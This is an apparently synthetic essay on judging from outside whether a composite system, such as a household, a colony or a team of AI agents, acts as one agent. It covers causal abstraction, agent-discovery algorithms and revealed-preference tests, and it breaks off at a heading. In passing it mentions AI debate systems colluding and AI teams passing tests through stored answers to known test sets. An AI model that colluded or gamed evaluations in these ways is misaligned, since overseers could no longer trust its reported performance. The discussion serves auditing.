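# Studying a composite agent made of interacting subagents from the outside

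## What a composite agent is and what an outside observer can know

A composite agent is a system that acts as an agent and whose parts are also agents. Families, firms and states are familiar examples, and teams of AI programs are a newer one. Some researchers also include the individual human mind. The people who study these systems mostly observe them from outside. An economist has a household's receipts, a biologist watches a colony's trails, and an auditor has an AI team's output and perhaps its logs. From this evidence, they try to work out whether the whole behaves as one agent and which parts are responsible for what.

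### Agents, subagents and composites

An agent here means a system whose behaviour an observer can predict well by ascribing goals and beliefs to it. In Daniel Filan's interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit, who leads the Alignment of Complex Systems research group in Prague, gives a working test, which is whether the description in terms of goals and beliefs is short and efficient. "The cat is chasing the mouse" takes six words, while a physical description of the same cat would be very long.

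Read loosely, this would count anything as an agent. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, point out that if an observer may ascribe any utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes that a system's choices maximise), a constant one always fits, because a system that is indifferent between all outcomes acts optimally whatever it does. Ascribing a constant utility function therefore predicts nothing about the system's behaviour. To exclude such cases, they reserve the term "non-trivial agent" for something whose behaviour differs between at least two settings of the mechanisms around it. If a commuter walks to the same platform at the same minute however the timetable changes, an observer has little reason to ascribe goals to them.

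A composite agent is made of interacting parts, and an observer can describe both the whole and at least some of the parts as agents. Those parts are its subagents.

A two-person household is a simple example of a composite agent. The household saves for a flat, and each partner also has wishes of their own. Kulveit's example of a healthy composite is a well-functioning family, which has some agency as a family and leaves its members better able to get what they want.

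The ant colony is a harder case. Jan Kulveit's *Hierarchical Agency* is a conversation with the language model Claude, which suggested that ascribing goals to a colony, such as surviving, growing and protecting the queen, may predict more than tracking how individual ants interact. Claude contrasted this with a random crowd, where individual behaviour and crowd physics predict more than goals do. Kulveit agreed, but neither offered a test. Even if goals are the better way to predict the colony, a few fixed rules may predict a single ant as well as goals do, in which case the colony is an agent but not a composite agent.

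In a team of language-model agents, it is also unclear whether the parts are agents. Boer and Sileno, in *Anchoring Distributed Agency*, describe ensembles in which components with different personas debate, criticise and refine each other's drafts. A "harness", the software around the models, keeps the memory, runs the control loop and executes the tool calls. They note that people often call these components agents even when they have little autonomy and one central program directs the work. A team of five "agents" may therefore contain anywhere from zero to five subagents.

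A composite agent can be a weaker agent than the subagents that make it up. Kulveit mentions a university's Tea Appreciation Society, which has some agency of its own but far less than any student in it.

### Three ways to predict a system

The definition of agent goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) distinguishes three stances from which an opponent might predict a chess computer's next move.

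To predict a chess computer's move from the physical stance, one works from the machine's actual state and the laws of nature, following the input energy through the circuits to the printed output. This is possible in principle but hopeless in practice, except for breakdowns, such as the machine being unplugged, which no other stance can predict. From the design stance, one divides the machine into functional parts and assumes that each does its job, so the prediction holds until something malfunctions. From the intentional stance, one asks what the most rational move would be, given the machine's goals, the rules of chess and whatever information or misinformation it has. This also assumes that the design is good, so the prediction can fail in a second way. Dennett thought that even the designers of the best chess programs of his day could no longer predict them from the design stance, which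 left the intentional stance. Boer and Sileno likewise say that the intentional stance produces more prediction errors but takes a fraction of the mental effort.

An observer can switch stances at will. In Dennett's account, the opponent uses the intentional stance, the redesigner the design stance, and the repairman the physical stance. With a composite system, an observer can also use different stances at different levels. A biologist may treat an ant colony as an agent and each ant as a mechanism with a function. Someone watching an AI team may say that the team is trying to make a program pass its tests, that the formatting component is doing what its template prescribes, and that the server has run out of memory. Of the three stances, the design stance is the one that divides a system into parts with jobs. A part is a candidate subagent if an observer cannot explain how it does its job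 without attributing goals and beliefs to it.

Dennett also observes that when a prediction based on an agent's presumed beliefs and desires fails, people first revise what they think the agent knew or how it weighs its goals, and question its rationality last. This is sensible when the agent is one person, but it can mislead someone observing a household. The observer can keep adjusting the imagined beliefs of "the household" for years and never consider that two people with different wishes made the choices.

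For Dennett, a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategy someone uses to predict it. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects to this kind of relativity because, if agency depends on the observer's frame of reference, it is a property of the perspective and not an objective feature of the system. The forum post *a phylogeny of agents* illustrates the relativity with a fully automated AI firm, which can be described as a market, a predictive processing system or a utility maximiser, and may count as aligned under one description and misaligned under another.

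The complaint is serious for anyone who wants to count the agents in the world. It matters less for prediction, because the observer can check whether the predictions come true, whichever stance they chose. *A Matter of Time* (2026) sets a much stricter bar for collectives. It requires evidence that the collective regenerates its own constraints, that it has its own norm of viability, and that the agency of its parts does not fully account for its relations of measurement and control. Memory and coordinated planning in a city or a nation would not be enough. Many households would probably fail this test, but that need not stop an economist from predicting their spending.

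### Four kinds of evidence, and degrees of "outside"

An observer's evidence about a composite system comes in four kinds.

| Evidence | Cost | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour of the whole | Low; records often exist already | Whether one set of goals predicts the choices | Which parts produced the choices |
| Behaviour of the parts | Higher; needs records for each part, and with people their consent | Who did what, when, and who communicated with whom | Whether a given part made any difference |
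| Results of interventions | High; needs control over the system, and may harm or alter it | Which outcomes depend on which part | What happens under conditions nobody tried |
| Self-reports | Very low; one asks | Reasons and plans that leave no other trace | Whether the account is true |

The behaviour of the whole is the easiest place to start, but it isn't enough to determine even a single agent's goals. Jørgensen and colleagues connect their point about constant utilities to the known result that one cannot in general recover a unique reward function from an agent's behaviour. A composite adds further ambiguity. A couple that buys a lot of fish may consist of two people who like fish, or of one who does and one who gives in.

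Records of the parts narrow this down, but an observer can mistake a shared cause for interaction between the parts. Two ants that turn at the same moment may be responding to each other or to the same scent. An intervention, a deliberate change to one part to see what else changes, can distinguish the two cases. The biologist can block the scent or remove one ant. In an AI team, the investigator can replace one model and rerun the task, though this isn't possible with some other composites, such as a marriage.

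When a composite agent reports on itself, it may be unclear which subagent is speaking. One partner may answer for the household, and the component that writes an AI team's final message may never have seen most of the work. People also give sincere but false accounts of their own reasons. Boer and Sileno suggest that a sincere report can mislead because an agent explaining its motives interprets its own behaviour much as an outside observer would.

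How much of this evidence an observer can get depends on their access to the system. An observer with the least access sees only the finished output. Boer and Sileno note that a harness can hide a workflow of many components behind one interface, so the user meets what looks like a single coherent agent. Legal accountability relies on a similar fiction, in which the obligations fall on the provider or deployer as one legal entity, however many parts the system has. With more access, the observer can choose the inputs and repeat the run. Kulveit told Filan that many questions about how AI systems interact need no more access than this; his group has had language models negotiate with each other, with car sales as one toy case. The next level of access adds complete logs of the messages between components, and the last adds the models' weights and activations. In the household example, the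 levels are total spending, each partner's spending, and separate interviews.

More access does not reliably bring more understanding. Dennett's chess programmers could see their whole program but could not predict its moves from it. Kulveit adds that in systems of many interacting parts, the structure of the interactions can explain much of the system's behaviour, and one can sometimes ignore the details of the individuals. For example, a court case follows a recognisable course regardless of which coffee the judge likes.

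### The theory that is missing

Game theory describes agents on the same level, person against person or country against country. Kulveit's complaint is that nothing comparably good exists for the vertical direction, between a whole and the parts that compose it. *Hierarchical Agency* sets out what he would want from a theory:

- Objects at every level are of the same type. A formalism in which agents vote and the result is a "contract" fails, because a contract is not an agent and cannot become a part of the next agent up.
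- It is expressive enough for real situations, including conflict between levels and cases where the whole gains agency at the expense of its parts.
- The objects represent intentionality, so that one can write down their goals and beliefs.

His hardest case is the cult. The members approve of what they do, and their utility functions match what the cult wants, so nothing looks wrong if we only consider whether their preferences are satisfied. Yet intuitively they have lost agency to the group. In the interview with Filan, he describes the limits of the available tools. Social choice theory goes from individual preferences to a collective result, and can't easily express that a corporation wants its employees to be more loyal. Markets and traders influence each other, but only through prices and orders, and even a few private deals outside the market change the dynamics. The objects in Cartesian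 frames, a formalism by Scott Garrabrant and others for dividing the world into agent and environment, have no goals.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, had already listed this gap as "multi-level modeling". The problem is how to hold several models of one world at different levels of description and move between them. The survey also describes how a composite agent can go wrong from within. For example, an agent that wants to save the world might create a subagent that only wants to make money, leaving two agents with different goals.

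*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) partly answers Kulveit's first requirement. It models every agent, part or whole, as a probability distribution over outcomes, where a high probability means that the agent both expects and favours the outcome. The whole's probability for each outcome is the product of the parts' probabilities, each raised to the power of that part's weight, rescaled so that the probabilities of all outcomes sum to one. A part gains from joining if its expected log-probability score is higher under the whole's distribution than under its own.

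A couple with equal weights is choosing a holiday. One partner puts 90% on staying home, 9% on the sea and 1% on the mountains, and the other swaps the figures for the sea and the mountains. Lee and colleagues' pooling rule gives about 94% for home and 3% for each trip. Both partners' scores rise from −0.358 to −0.318, because the pool raises the probability of staying home, which they both favour, and lowers the combined probability of the trips, which they disagree about. Plain averaging gives 90%, 5% and 5%, and both scores fall to −0.445. Lee and colleagues prove that averaging can never make some members better off without making others worse off. Their own rule can't do so either when two agents with different distributions face only two outcomes. The pooled probability then lies between the agents' own probabilities, so at least one agent's favourite outcome gets a lower probability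 than that agent gave it.

This meets the requirement for a single type, and the whole can itself be part of something larger. It falls short of the other two requirements because one distribution has to represent both belief and desire, and the analysis covers only a single moment of choice. It is hard to see how it could represent a cult's wish to change its members.

Some readers of Kulveit's post doubted that a single formalism is the right goal. One commenter pointed out that economics and psychology use mathematics for parts of a system and combine many tools to study the whole. Another, drawing on physics, warned that the rules can change completely between small and large scales. Kulveit replied that some tasks still need the precision of a single formalism, above all specifying how a system's values may change. No general method yet derives a description of the whole from a description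 of the parts, so an outside investigator needs separate evidence for each level.

### Is a mind a composite agent?

The idea that a mind consists of agents is best known from *The Society of Mind* (1986), by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Closer To Truth's *Minsky's Society of Mind* summarises the book as saying that many simple, mindless agents, connected in layers, produce thought together without a central self directing them. *Examining the Society of Mind* puts each of these agents on the scale of a subroutine or a data structure, and warns against picturing Minsky's societies as much like human communities. We predict a subroutine's behaviour from the design stance, so most of Minsky's agents are not subagents by the definition above. His book therefore supports the idea of a mind made of agents less than its use of the word "agent" suggests.

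Kulveit uses a stronger sense, in which his desires to reduce the risks from AI, drink good tea and spend time with his partner are parts of himself that can be modeled as agents. Relations between these parts can be better or worse, ranging from an internal dictatorship, where one part suppresses the others, to an arrangement that benefits them all.

A commenter on *Hierarchical Agency* rejected this outright, arguing that several agents are a very poor model of a single human mind. The commenter said that the idea is far more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists, and that describing a mind this way is possible but not very useful. The commenter also expects the first human-level AI systems to have separate components that are not much like agents. Filan told Kulveit that he was not sure he accepted the picture.

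Neither side cited an experiment, so the exchange settles little. Everyone involved grants that minds have components and that people have conflicting desires. They disagree about whether attributing goals and beliefs to a component predicts anything that a list of desires and functions would miss. The commenter's standard, that calling the parts agents must be useful, is the right one. It applies equally to households and AI teams, where people call the parts agents so naturally that they seldom check whether doing so is useful.

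### The order of work

An investigator first draws a boundary around the system and decides what behaviour to predict. They then ask whether a one-agent model, which describes the whole as a single agent with one set of goals, predicts that behaviour and still does so when conditions change. Causal abstraction gives this question an exact form. If the system's choices do not fit one set of goals, the investigator can try a model with several decision makers, which economists have learned to test on household data. With either kind of model, the investigator can ask what can be inferred about the parts' goals from the goals of the whole, and the reverse, and measure how far the parts act together rather than merely alongside each other. Interventions come later because they take a lot of resources, and because by then the investigator has definite guesses about what each part does. It is worth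 collecting the system's own account of itself early, while memories and logs are fresh, but waiting to judge it until there is independent evidence to compare it with.

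## Testing whether the whole behaves as one agent

A one-agent model can fit years of records and still make wrong predictions as soon as the system's circumstances change. If a household's income and the prices it faces have hardly changed, almost any set of goals will explain what it buys. An investigator therefore tests for agency by changing the system's circumstances, or finding a time when they changed anyway, and comparing the response with what the ascribed goals predict.

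### Agents adapt when their actions have different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy, the rule by which they choose, if their actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock of exactly the right size to block a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

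In their worked example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it aims for with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides to the opposite side. Aiming right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and aiming left with probability 0.3. If the experimenter changes the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, these two probabilities swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change will aim left.

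Further interventions separate what the mouse wants from what it uses to get it. The mouse also adapts to the ice, because if the ice usually sent it the opposite way, it would do better to aim away from the cheese. If the experimenter makes the chance of cheese the same wherever the mouse ends up, the mouse no longer has a reason to adapt to the ice, so the mouse's position mattered only as a means to the cheese.

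Kenton and colleagues turn this into an algorithm that varies one variable at a time while holding the others fixed. They prove that it correctly identifies which variables are decisions, which are goals, and which goals belong to which decisions. The proof relies on the strong assumptions that agents know about every change, respond optimally to it, and never switch between equally good policies without a reason. Real households and firms don't meet these assumptions. If a household doesn't respond to a price cut, it may have no stable goals, or its members may not know about the cut.

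### The consistency test

The algorithm looks for agents among the variables the investigator has already chosen. Jørgensen and colleagues ask whether one agent in a coarser model can represent several agents in a detailed one. They use causal abstraction, in which a simpler causal model predicts the same effects of interventions as a detailed one. Their procedure has five steps.

1. Model the parts. List the variables that describe what happens, such as actions, states and payments, and for each variable the mechanism that sets it. The mechanism of a decision is the policy of whoever makes it. Since the parts adapt to each other, the detailed model predicts equilibria, which are combinations of policies that no part would depart from on its own.
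2. Propose a one-agent model. It has fewer variables, a single decision maker for the group, a utility function and a standard of rationality. The usual standard is best response, which means choosing whatever has the highest expected utility given everything else.
3. Write the translations. Match each variable of the one-agent model with one or more variables of the detailed model, never using a detailed variable twice. Some detailed variables may have no match. One translation converts values, so that two partners' petrol purchases add up to the household's. Another converts interventions on the detailed mechanisms into interventions on the simple ones.
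4. Compare two routes. On one route, intervene in the detailed system, let the parts settle, and translate the result. On the other, translate the intervention and read the result off the one-agent model. Do this for every intervention that has a translation, and also with no intervention at all.
5. Check the decision maker in the one-agent model. Its choices must be rational for its utility function in every setting, and they must differ between at least two settings, or the agency is trivial.

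The condition in the fourth step can be written as

P( τ(L) | do(i) ) = P( H | do(ω(i)) )

L stands for the variables of the detailed model and H for those of the one-agent model. An intervention on the detailed mechanisms is written i, and do(i) means carrying it out. The function τ translates values, and ω translates interventions. Intervening and then translating must give the same probabilities as translating and then intervening. If the system has several equilibria, each side of the equation is a set of distributions, and the two sets must be equal.

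Suppose a government taxes petrol. An economist can let both partners in a household react to the new price and add up what they buy, or put the new price into a model that treats the household as one agent and calculate its best purchase. If the two results agree for every tax in the range studied, the one-agent model is valid for that range. It may still fail for a change the economist never translated into the household model, such as one partner losing a job.

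No real system will satisfy the equation exactly, so an investigator has to choose how to measure the mismatch and how much to tolerate. Jørgensen and colleagues think the right choice depends on the application.

### Two parts that don't want the reward, and a whole that does

Actor-critic algorithms are common in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor chooses actions and learns from the critic's predictions rather than from the reward.

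Jørgensen and colleagues analyse a version with a single step, two actions and two possible resulting states. Neither the actor nor the critic has the reward as its utility. The critic's utility is minus the squared difference between its prediction and the reward, so its utility can be as high with a reliably low reward as with a reliably high one. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction for the chosen action.

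Suppose action 1 leads to state 1 with probability 0.7, and action 0 leads there with probability 0.2. State 1 pays the reward with probability 0.9 and state 0 with probability 0.1. An accurate critic predicts 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 for action 1 and 0.26 for action 0, and the actor chooses action 1. If the experimenter swaps the reward probabilities of the two states, the predictions become 0.34 and 0.74, and the actor switches to action 0.

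The one-agent model keeps the action, the state and the reward and drops the critic. An agent that wanted the reward would compare the same two numbers as the actor and make the same choice, before and after the swap. The proof extends this to any values of the four probabilities, because the actor's comparison of predictions is the same inequality as the single agent's comparison of expected rewards.

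A standard graphical criterion, applied to the diagram of the two parts, finds that neither part has an incentive to influence the state, although the system clearly steers towards high-reward states. Kenton and colleagues had suggested using a one-agent diagram instead, in which the incentive appears. Jørgensen and colleagues argue that this diagram is valid, which resolves the discrepancy. An auditor who checked only the incentives of each component would have missed the incentive of the whole system.

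The result depends on the critic being right about both actions. The critic's own utility doesn't guarantee this, because it depends only on the prediction for the action the actor takes. The critic could stay wrong for a long time about an action the actor never tries, and the pair would then fail to maximise the reward. The analysis also describes the pair only after learning has settled. Finally, the one-agent model can't represent tampering with the critic, because it doesn't include one. If someone reversed the critic's predictions, the actor would pick the worse action, which the one-agent model wouldn't predict.

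### Two parts with the same goal, and no single agent

Parts can have identical goals without amounting to one agent. Jørgensen and colleagues give an example in which two players each choose 0 or 1 and share one payoff. They get 2 if both choose 1, 1 if both choose 0, and nothing if they differ.

A single agent controlling both choices would always pick 1 and 1. Two players who each respond as well as possible to the other can also settle at 0 and 0, since either would lose by switching alone. The detailed model therefore has two equilibria and the one-agent model has only one, so the condition fails. The players might appear perfectly matched in both equilibria on a statistical measure of coordination, but the measure would not show that 0 and 0 is worse than the outcome a single agent would choose.

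The result changes if each player chooses as if moving first and expects the other to adapt. Both then choose 1, and the one-agent model is valid. So whether the pair is one agent depends on how its members reason about each other as well as on what they want. For example, a couple with the same tastes can still end up at a restaurant neither likes if each assumes the other has chosen it.

The two methods give different results in this case. The algorithm of Kenton and colleagues assigns all decisions linked to the same goal variable to one agent, because it assumes that only separate agents reason about their decisions independently. It would count the two players as one agent even when they are stuck at 0 and 0. This is a serious limitation for someone studying a composite agent, since they are often trying to find out whether the parts reason separately.

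### Five countries voting on pollution

Jørgensen and colleagues also tried the method on a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens between them. Each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizens gain from their own country's pollution q, up to a point, and lose from the world total Q. Each citizen's utility is aq − bq² − dQ², where a, b and d differ from person to person. The interventions lower the citizens' values of a, as a tax or a campaign might.

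The one-agent model gives each country a utility function of the same shape, Aq − Bq² − DQ². If countries respond optimally to each other, each one pollutes

q = A/(2B) − (D/B)Q

so only the ratios A/B and D/B matter. To estimate a country's D/B, the researchers intervened on citizens of the other countries only and recorded how its pollution changed with the world total. They then trained a neural network to translate the 1,000 individual changes into five values of A/B. The network learned from 1,000 interventions, and they tested it on 500 new ones. For comparison they used a baseline that always predicts the pollution levels from before any intervention.

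They compared three ways of voting. In Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, citizens report their preferences, and the country adopts the level with the highest total utility for its citizens. Payments make honest reporting each citizen's best strategy. In median voting, the country adopts the median vote. Under a random dictator, one randomly chosen citizen decides for each country.

| Voting rule | Error of the baseline | Error of the one-agent models | Difference |
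|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95% lower |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | 89% lower |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | 9% higher |

The errors are mean absolute errors in predicted pollution, added up over the five countries.

The method succeeds with Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting because of the assumed shape of the utility function. A sum of functions of the form aq − bq² − dQ² has the same form, so a country that maximises the total is exactly the agent that the model describes. Jørgensen and colleagues note this and use the voting rule to check the method. The remaining error of 0.062 comes from the neural network.

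Median voting is a better test because a median isn't guaranteed to behave like an agent with such a utility function. The assumed shape still helps the fit, because each citizen's preferred level falls linearly as pollution abroad rises, which makes the country's response linear too as long as the same citizen is the median. If citizens had more varied kinds of preferences, the fit could be much worse.

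Another problem is that the translation is flexible enough to fit any five pollution levels that a voting rule might produce. Setting each country's A/B to 2(q + (D/B)Q) makes the one-agent models reproduce those levels exactly. The network calculates each country's value from the changes for all 1,000 citizens, so it could in principle fit almost any regular pattern, which would then be interpreted as the country's preferences. The low errors on new interventions show that the outcomes are predictable, but they are weaker evidence that the countries are agents, because the only comparison is with a baseline that ignores the interventions. A better comparison would be with a network of the same size that predicts pollution directly. It would also help to let only a country's own citizens influence its A/B. The model would then be wrong whenever events abroad affected a country's choice other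 than through total pollution.

The random dictator fails even though the researchers replaced their usual estimate of D/B, which the lottery would have biased, with the average of the citizens' own ratios. The baseline's error is almost four times as large under this rule as under the others, which suggests that the randomness of the draw accounts for most of that error. Once the lottery has picked a dictator, the country behaves exactly like that one citizen, but no single set of goals lasts from one draw to the next.

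### When the whole cannot be an agent

A regulator may want assurance that a group of components has not become an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues prove one result of this kind, their Proposition 16. It concerns a one-agent model that passes the consistency test and in which every setting corresponds to some possible intervention on the detailed system. The single decision maker in such a model cannot be a non-trivial agent if two conditions hold:

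- The parts that make up the decision have fixed mechanisms, so none of them changes its rule when mechanisms elsewhere change.
- The translation of whatever the decision responds to loses no information, so that different situations in the detailed model remain different in the simple one.

This is because any two settings of the simple model's surroundings correspond to interventions on the detailed model. The parts follow the same rules under both interventions, so they respond to any given situation in the same way. The translation keeps different situations distinct, so the simple decision maker also responds in the same way. Since this holds for any two settings, its response to a given situation never depends on the setting, which is the definition of trivial agency.

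The condition about information prevents a kind of false alarm. Suppose a ticket office has a fixed rule of opening a second window when more than ten people are waiting, but an observer records only whether there is a queue. The second window opens for perhaps a tenth of the queues on ordinary days, when they are short, and for most of them on holidays, when they are long. From these records, the office seems to have changed its policy for the holidays, although its rule has stayed the same.

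The proposition excludes less than a regulator would like, because it doesn't cover groups whose parts adapt, and those are the worrying cases. Jørgensen and colleagues call it a first example and hope for stronger theorems that could, for instance, help rule out collusion between AI systems made to debate each other. The safety of such debates depends on the two sides remaining opponents. Nobody has yet shown that a real debate system meets the conditions.

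It can also be unclear whether a part has a fixed mechanism. In a team of language models with frozen weights, an investigator may treat the weights as the mechanism. Then no component ever changes its mechanism, and if the translation also loses no information, the team is not a non-trivial agent, however skilfully it reacts to text. The investigator may instead treat the mechanism as the rule a component follows after reading its briefing. A new briefing then changes the mechanism, so the proposition no longer applies.

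Kenton and colleagues consider the same question for a thermostat. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat keeps operating as before, so it is not an agent by their definition. If the designers had known about the rewiring, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Likewise, a trained reinforcement-learning policy is usually not an agent once its designers have frozen it, but the training process is.

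### Boundaries, variables and rival descriptions

Such cases suggest that no system is an agent in itself, apart from the way someone describes it. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, defend this as a general claim. They argue that every measurement of agency depends on a frame, which consists of four choices:

- A boundary between the system and its surroundings. The physicist Niels Bohr's example was a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or as part of the world, depending on the activity.
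- The causal variables used to decide whether the system is the source of its own actions. With some variables a causal analysis finds an agent, and with others it finds none in the same system.
- A principle for separating real goals from empty ones. A broken thermostat that always sets 20 degrees fits the goal of setting 20 degrees, and a rock fits the goal of rolling downhill.
- A standard for what counts as adapting. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, and not adaptive if only a change in the rule does.

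Abel and colleagues describe their argument as philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work. Their examples make it hard to deny that the verdict depends on these choices. They also call the choices arbitrary, but that does not follow. The measured length of a coastline depends on the length of the ruler, but a sailor still has good reasons to prefer one ruler to another. Abel and colleagues mention one reason to prefer some choices over others, Dennett's proposal to describe a system in whatever way is most useful for prediction. And once an investigator has fixed the variables and translations, the investigator cannot choose whether the consistency condition holds.

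The choice of goals needs the most care because it is the easiest to abuse. Requiring behaviour to differ between two settings excludes systems that never adapt, but it does not exclude empty goals. A household that changes its purchases with every price still fits a constant utility function, because such a function ranks all purchases equally. An investigator can also write down a utility function that rewards the household for buying whatever it bought at each price. This function fits every past purchase but predicts no new ones. The investigator can avoid both problems by fixing the utility function using some of the interventions and then requiring it to predict definite choices under others.

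*Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (Biehl, 2018) tries to discover the boundaries of entities instead of choosing them, using only the statistics of simple simulated worlds. It defines an entity as a pattern in space and time in which every part makes every other part more probable. A living body fits this definition because half a body is far rarer than a whole one. A soap bubble fits too, so finding an entity is only a first step towards finding an agent. The calculation is also infeasible for large systems without heavy approximation. For households and firms, investigators will continue to take the boundary from law, custom or the question they are studying.

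Suppose the components of the fully automated AI firm pay each other for computing time out of their own budgets. Modelling the firm as a market or as a single profit maximiser may lead to the same forecast of its response to a rise in electricity prices. An investigator can distinguish the two models by moving money from one component's budget to another's while keeping the total unchanged. A single profit maximiser has no reason to change what the firm does, but in a market of components with different goals, the richer component gets more of what it wants. If no feasible intervention distinguishes two descriptions, the investigator can use the simpler one.

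Some apparent conflicts between descriptions of an agent disappear when each description comes with a definite prediction. An analyst who models a firm as a rational economic agent may find that it obeys the law and responds properly to prices. Another analyst, who studies the firm's dealings with competitors, may find that it is contributing to a race that harms everyone. Both findings can be true because they concern different outcomes, even if people summarise them by calling the firm aligned and misaligned at once.

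### Is successful prediction enough?

Jørgensen and colleagues take the behavioural view that a group is a collective agent if we can predict what it does by treating it as an agent. They add that the philosophical concept may involve more than this. Dennett's account of intentional systems also relies on whether such predictions succeed. Critics reply that two systems could behave identically but only one be an agent, because of differences in their internal processes.

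The best-known argument for this comes from the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block discusses intelligence, in the sense of having thought or reason, but the argument also applies to agency. Only finitely many conversations can be typed in an hour, so a large team of programmers could in principle list all those in which one side's replies are sensible. A machine could then reply to a questioner by finding a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and printing the next line. Block concludes that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", even though it would respond sensibly to anything the questioner might type.

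The example also applies to tests that use interventions. Block stipulates that the machine would respond correctly to every possible input, not only those it actually receives. A lookup table that covered every intervention in the investigator's range would also satisfy the consistency condition.

One objection Block considers is that any artificial machine's intelligence would belong to its programmers. He answers that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own, whereas the programmers of the machine Block describes have already thought of every joke it makes. Another objection is that he is merely redefining "intelligence". He replies with the case of Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Everyone would stop admiring Jones's chess on learning how he did it, so the ordinary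 concept of intelligence already takes account of the method. A third objection is that Block favours human ways of thinking. He replies that he excludes only one kind of processing, and that Martians who behaved as we do but had quite different psychological mechanisms would still be intelligent.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply to Block, accepts that his machine lacks intelligence but argues that the reason is its linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings. If that is right, behaviour is still enough to decide whether a system is intelligent, and Block has described the machine's behaviour too generously.

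A more practical reply is that the table would be too large to build. If a questioner had only 100 possible remarks at each of 50 turns, it would need 10¹⁰⁰ branches, and the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Any real system that handles such a range of inputs must work in a more compact way. Good behaviour across a wide range of unforeseen changes is therefore strong evidence against a lookup table, though this doesn't refute Block, who needs only the possibility in principle to show that behaviour and intelligence are different things. Small tables are still a danger, because an AI team may have stored answers to a well-known set of test problems, and a firm may follow a manual written for exactly the emergencies its inspectors rehearse. The investigator should therefore include changes that nobody could have prepared for.

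The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit take a position between these two in *Group Agency* (2011). As Jørgensen and colleagues summarise it, a group is an agent in its own right if it has states that represent the world, states that motivate it, and a capacity to process both. Its members need not share those beliefs or desires. A company might meet this standard through its accounts, its adopted strategy and a board that revises one in light of the other. Some groups may lack the capacity to process their states, since majority votes on connected questions can leave a group with contradictory views, a problem known as the discursive dilemma. Block's machine would probably fail the standard because, apart from its place in the conversation, it has no states that represent or motivate anything.

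For composite agents, Jones's chess is a more useful warning than the lookup table. Suppose that in the pollution simulation one citizen of each country ruled permanently. Each country would then fit the one-agent model exactly, with the ruler's utility function as its own, and the other citizens would contribute nothing. A household in which one partner decides everything would fit it too. Successful prediction is enough for someone who only wants to forecast what the country or household will do under changes like those already tested. But it does not show whether the goals in the model belong to the group, to a compromise among its members or to one person, and anyone forecasting what happens when that person leaves needs to know which.

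## Testing choices for more than one decision maker

Economists can use records of what a household bought and at what prices to show that no single person with stable tastes could have made those purchases, even though the records don't show who wanted what. With enough data, they can also test whether several people bargaining efficiently could have made the purchases, and estimate how many people influenced the decisions.

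### What purchases reveal

If a household buys one bundle of goods when it could have afforded another, economists infer that it likes the first at least as much as the second. They call this method revealed preference, and its central test is the generalized axiom of revealed preference. Here pᵢ denotes the prices in period i, qᵢ the bundle the household bought in that period, and pᵢ·qⱼ the cost of bundle qⱼ at prices pᵢ.

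1. Bundle i is directly revealed preferred to bundle j if pᵢ·qᵢ ≥ pᵢ·qⱼ, which means that the household could have afforded j when it bought i.
2. Bundle i is revealed preferred to bundle j if a chain of such direct comparisons leads from i to j.
3. The purchases satisfy the axiom if, whenever bundle i is revealed preferred to bundle j, pⱼ·qⱼ ≤ pⱼ·qᵢ. In other words, when the household bought j, the preferred bundle i was no cheaper.

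Building on work by Sydney Afriat, the economist Hal Varian proved in 1982 that purchases satisfy the axiom exactly when a single utility function can explain them all. For any bundle of goods, the function must rank some other bundle higher, which rules out a constant function.

Suppose a household buys two goods. In the first period, prices are (1, 2) and it buys the quantities (1, 2). In the second period, prices are (2, 1) and it buys (2, 1). It spends 5 each time. The second bundle would have cost 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4 in the first period, so the household seems to prefer the first bundle. But the first bundle would also have cost 4 in the second period, so the household seems to prefer the second. No single stable utility function fits both choices.

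Two people with stable tastes could have made these purchases. Suppose one partner wants only the first good and the other wants only the second. In the first period, the first partner controls 20% of the budget of 5 and buys one unit at a price of 1, while the second partner spends the other 80% on two units at a price of 2 each. In the second period the shares swap, so the first partner spends 4 on two units at a price of 2 each, and the second partner buys one unit at a price of 1. The household's total purchases are (1, 2) and then (2, 1), as before.

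### Russian singles and couples

Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen (2009), in *Opening the Black Box of Intrahousehold Decision Making*, applied the axiom to Russian households that a national survey had visited eight times between 1994 and 2003. They tracked 21 goods, from bread and potatoes to car fuel and rent, and kept only households made up entirely of one or two employed adults. They tested each household separately, so differences in taste between households could not cause a violation.

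None of the 108 people living alone violated the axiom, but 31 of the 148 couples (21%) did. Seven of these couples, for example, made consistent choices within the first two observations and within the last six, but not when the two sets were combined.

The people living alone serve as a control group for errors in the data. Such errors could have caused violations by themselves, since each survey round covered only one week's consumption and the prices were regional averages, but they should have caused some violations among the people living alone too.

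### The collective model

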